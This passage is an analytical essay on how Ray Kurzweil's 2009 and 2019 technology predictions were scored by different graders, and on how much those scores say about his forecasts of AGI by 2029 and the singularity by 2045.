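For some sentences, no choice of rule helps much, because two careful graders could agree on every fact and still give opposite grades. Kurzweil wrote that many children "learn to read on their own using personal computers" before they start grade school. About four million American children reach school age each year. If 1% of them had learned this way, one grader could count 40,000 children as many, and another could decide that 1% is too few. A grader must also decide whether recognizing a few words counts as reading, and whether a child whose parent chose the software and sat nearby was learning alone.

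A grader could define "many" as a specific share of children, such as a tenth or a half. But anyone choosing the share after 2009 can find out, or guess, which choice makes the prediction true. Asking people who know nothing about the outcome how they interpret the prediction would be fairer, though this takes more work and they may not agree either.

The other option is to leave such sentences out, as Luu did with the vaguest entries. Being vague then doesn't lower a forecaster's score, and the score depends heavily on what the grader considers too vague to judge. Luu left out one of Kurzweil's best results, the prediction that a $1,000 computer could perform a trillion calculations per second, because it did not define a calculation.

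## What the record says about dates for AGI and the singularity

Kurzweil's admirers cite his score mainly to argue about the future. They reason that because he was right about 2009, his method can be trusted when it predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, briefly makes this argument in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026). He says that Kurzweil has been right about when things would happen as well as whether they would, and that AGI is three years away. The piece also advertises Diamandis's new book, offering readers who bought 100 copies a ticket to hear the two men talk for five hours.

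Diamandis's examples are not among the 147 predictions for 2009 that the statistic covers. He lists the collapse of the Soviet Union, the growth of the Internet and a computer's victory over the world chess champion, all of which Kurzweil predicted around 1990. The chess prediction supports his case best, because it is an AI milestone with a date. Kurzweil said it would happen by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Diamandis also credits Kurzweil with predicting self-driving cars, which Kurzweil himself named when Fortune (2017) asked him for a prediction that had failed.

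Kurzweil himself cites his record to support his prediction of AGI by 2029. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he told the podcast *Intelligent Machines* in March 2025 that 86% of the 147 predictions were "correct within one year". His 2010 essay had allowed a margin of a couple of years.

Kurzweil said on Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on a chart of how much computing power a dollar buys. He had reasoned that a machine would need about a trillion calculations per second to do what people can do, a level the chart reached in 2029. He probably meant a trillion per dollar, since the chart counts calculations per dollar. At that price, a 20-petaflop machine, his estimate for the brain, would cost $20,000. The figure can't be right as a total, because a $1,000 PC could already do about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He also called the chart a straight line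 on a logarithmic scale, which describes ordinary exponential growth. He now seems to be defending a weaker claim than his earlier one of doubly exponential growth, which would curve upward on that scale.

The chart can only give a date for the hardware. In a talk transcribed on the LifeArchitect site as *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil adds that better software multiplies the gains from better hardware. But speeding up a program for a familiar task is different from writing one for a task that nobody knows how to automate. Anyone who uses the 2009 score to support the 2029 date is therefore also trusting Kurzweil's judgement about software.

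### Would other people have got them right?

A correct prediction strongly supports a forecaster's method only if people without the method would probably have missed it. Suppose a sound method would get a certain prediction right 90% of the time and an informed outsider would get it right 80% of the time. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the method is sound, rather than no better than the outsider, by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the outsider would get it right only 10% of the time, it multiplies those odds by nine.

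In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie raises this problem with one of Kurzweil's most admired predictions. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries, databases and information services. About two million people had Internet access that year, and 124 million had it by 2000. But since 1981 the French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, an online service for buying train tickets, leaving messages and ordering goods. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of these terminals. In the United States, about 40 online services had a total of 750,000 customers.

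Rennie grants that these precedents don't discredit the prediction, and some of his evidence helps Kurzweil's case. The 1987 newspaper article he quotes on Minitel opened with a lament that the American vision of an electronic society had "proved illusory". An informed American in 1990 could have known all about Minitel and still have predicted that nothing like it would catch on in the United States.

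Armstrong was wary of hindsight and thought earlier sources proved little unless someone could measure how mainstream and believable they had been. Two readers of his panel's results showed how hard this is to judge when they argued about Kurzweil's prediction that China would become a powerful economic player. One thought this was obvious in 1999. The other replied that people had once been just as sure about Japan, and that corruption or unrest could have stopped China's growth. The first answered that China has more than ten times Japan's population, so it would be a major economic power even if its income per person stalled at Japan's level.

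Luu thinks that most of Kurzweil's successes were safe bets and that boldness therefore doesn't excuse his failures. Luu argues that if two people each make 40 safe bets and win seven, the one who also makes 22 wild bets and loses them all deserves no extra credit. The reasoning is sound, but Luu had only four successes to generalize from.

Graders would have needed to know what an informed person without Kurzweil's method would have scored on the same questions to settle the matter. The panel's 42% is a good result if that baseline was 20% and a poor one if it was 50%. Armstrong wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked how to calculate chance, someone replied that it was a subjective impression, since the predictions were too varied for a proper base rate. Luu's scores for other futurists, such as 10% for Patrick Dixon and 3% for the physicist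 Michio Kaku, can't serve as a baseline because those futurists made different predictions.

One reader remembered reading the book in high school, when it came out, and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. The reader promised to look for the copy. The notes would have been a modest but real baseline, because they were written before anyone knew the answers. They would still have slightly overstated the teenager's forecasting ability, since agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it.

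### Predictions that depend on the same invention

The 2009 predictions are also less of a test than their number suggests, because many of them depended on the same few technologies. Readers of *Disappointment in the Future* noticed that many of the failures involved speech recognition. It was needed for people to dictate most of their text, for deaf people to commonly carry machines that captioned conversations, and for callers to use a translating telephone. One reader looked at 18 predictions that had not come true in society and judged that the technology existed for 12 of them. Five of the other six involved speech recognition.

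If *n* predictions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, together they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 147 predictions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the problem affects Kurzweil's successes as much as his failures. As a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would turn out right or wrong together.

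The 2009 predictions most similar to the AGI forecast are those that required a computer to do something people do with their minds, such as transcribing speech or translating a conversation. A forecast about chip prices has little in common with one about AGI. Kurzweil was too early on both transcription and translation, even though speech recognition was his own field.

Around 2020, another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* was more impressed. Live captions and translation apps had only become practical in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending the methods of the time. Kurzweil seemed to have done better on software than on hardware or biology. Both observations can be true, because he foresaw what machines would be able to do but expected it about a decade too soon.

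### Trusting the model more than the forecaster

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought a score of 42% was impressive because the predictions were often quite specific. They took it as support for Kurzweil's main model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially. But Kurzweil had given himself a much higher score, which suggested to them that he made poor use of feedback. They therefore recommended paying more attention to the model than to his personal judgement.

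They accepted only part of the model. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also covers the evolution of life and the whole history of technology, and they tested this broader version by imagining different histories. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. Either event would have shifted the dates on Kurzweil's curve, so the curve can't be a law. It is much harder to imagine technological civilization surviving the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing.

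The 42% supports even the narrower model less than they suggest. The panel's total includes predictions about schools, war and the economy, so it does not show how Kurzweil did on the ones that follow from the computing curve. Their advice is also hard to apply to the AGI date, because Kurzweil had to judge how much computing power a mind requires and how soon the software would follow.

His forecasts about life extension give more reason to worry about feedback. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that, within a decade, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In the 2025 interview with TWiT, he expected people who look after themselves to gain a full year for each year they live by 2032. Over those 24 years, the predicted date became 21 years later. His date for AGI, however, has not changed since 1999.

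In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), Yudkowsky asked where Kurzweil had found "all these burdensome details", but warned readers not to conclude that technological progress must be slow. He also didn't want them to replace Kurzweil's vision with their own, since the information needed to foresee the future is often unavailable. One commenter still expected slow progress, and told people who feared a sudden takeoff in technology to remember "the modest fate of Dragon NaturallySpeaking", a dictation program. The commenter was right that engineering problems delay new products, but dictation turned out to be a poor guide to how fast AI would later advance.

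Yudkowsky's complaint applies more to Kurzweil's prediction of the singularity by 2045 than to his single claim of AGI by 2029. The singularity prediction has many parts, since he also expects people to merge with AI, to do so without surgery, and to become a million times smarter.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong organized a second grading, of the predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements, about 29 for each statement, compared with three in the first panel. The results were much worse:

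| Verdict | Share of judgements, 2009 predictions | Share of judgements, 2019 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. These were about virtual presence or touch, such as the claim that a fully convincing "tactile environment" was widely available. The statement they rated most accurate was that the underclass would still be an issue. The second was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, yet databases would record almost everything they did. Armstrong thought this prediction was far from trivial in 1999. He suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have been a lot worse, though again he had no baseline.

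Both gradings came up in a dispute about whether anyone can forecast AI decades ahead. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended such forecasts against the objection that futurists have a hopeless record. His main evidence was a study he had commissioned on the predictions of three science fiction writers. It found that Isaac Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine" because his predictions were too aggressive but included some notable hits. He argued that if casual guesses did this well, people should take more careful forecasts of AI seriously.

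Luu replied that Karnofsky had misread the data on Kurzweil by taking the 12% of votes for "true" to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu also said that Karnofsky made the record look even better by counting "weakly true" as a success. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction, with 1 for true and 5 for false. Only 3 of the 105 averages, about 3%, rounded to "true".

Luu is right that a share of votes is not a share of predictions, but averaging the grades pulls predictions toward the middle of the scale. If 25 of 30 graders call a prediction true and the other five call it false, the average is (25 × 1 + 5 × 5)/30, or about 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging affects the failures too. About half the votes were "false", but only 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%, averaged 4.5 or higher. So the 3% is the share of predictions that nearly everybody accepted, while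 the 12% is roughly the chance that a random grader would call a random prediction true. Luu also dismissed the vote totals because graders could skip statements. For 2019 this hardly matters, since 24 of the 34 graded every statement, and excluding the four who had skipped some left the results the same to two significant figures.

Kurzweil's record for 2019 isn't good by either percentage. The more important part of Luu's reply is about the forecasts Karnofsky was defending. One of them gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2055. Luu objects that the model behind it depends heavily on how much cheaper computing will get. The model gives a 34% chance by 2100 with no further improvement, and 88% with unlimited computing power. Luu argues that if nobody has good grounds for an estimate between those extremes,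 adding a probability doesn't make the forecast more reliable than Kurzweil's.

The second grading also led readers to ask whether Kurzweil had predicted the right events but the wrong years. One reader gave a 15% chance that he was simply ten years early and a 25% chance that everything takes twice as long as he expects. A ten-year delay would move his AGI date from 2029 to 2039, while doubling the 30 years from 1999 would move it to 2059. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern, only a mixture of predictions that were right, premature or wrong.

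### Three years before the date

By late 2026, people can judge the 2029 date by looking at AI itself, without having to rely on Kurzweil's record. Diamandis points out that within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, GPT-4 was passing the bar exam and writing code. He takes the models of early 2026 as a sign that Kurzweil is on track.

Kurzweil now defines AGI as the ability to do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". That is a much higher standard than passing one profession's exam. His predicted date is about three years away, and recent forecasts differ on whether AI will meet the standard by then.

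The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the most distant dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a much nearer one in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), though earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil took a middle position in a debate that Patel also published in November.

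| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI does what an expert in every field can do, all at once | 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it comes this century) |
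| Experts in the same survey | The same | 2050 (median, if it comes this century) |

Different definitions can't explain the whole spread. Beating a 90th-percentile professional sounds easier than matching the best expert, yet the people asked about the easier milestone gave later dates. They answered in April and May, about half a year before Patel changed his mind. He cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. But two weeks after Patel's announcement, Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

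None of this changes the score for 2009. People did not dictate most of their text that year, even if computers understand speech well now. Diamandis concludes from ChatGPT and its successors that Kurzweil was right all along, but these systems are new evidence about the 2029 date. That evidence would be just as strong if Kurzweil had never written about 2009.

A poor score doesn't refute the date either. Many of the 2009 predictions failed because people did not want a product or because it arrived late, and neither kind of failure is much evidence about what AI can do by 2029. The score mattered more in 2010, when sceptics and admirers had little other evidence.

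Kurzweil's AGI prediction, unlike his predictions for 2009, can be compared with a rival forecast. He recalls that Stanford held a conference about it in 2000, and that about 80% of the several hundred experts there agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. If it arrives by 2029, about seven decades earlier than they expected, that would be strong evidence for his view of computing, even if he was wrong about how researchers would build it. According to IEEE Spectrum, he expected them to reverse engineer the human brain, which is not how companies built today's leading models.

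Success in 2029 would be weaker evidence about 2045, partly because Kurzweil's supporters don't agree on what he has predicted. Diamandis describes the singularity as when AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins to improve itself. Kurzweil told TWiT that it is when people become a million times smarter by merging with AI. Diamandis's version could happen without Kurzweil's, so graders in 2045 may again have to argue about what Kurzweil meant.
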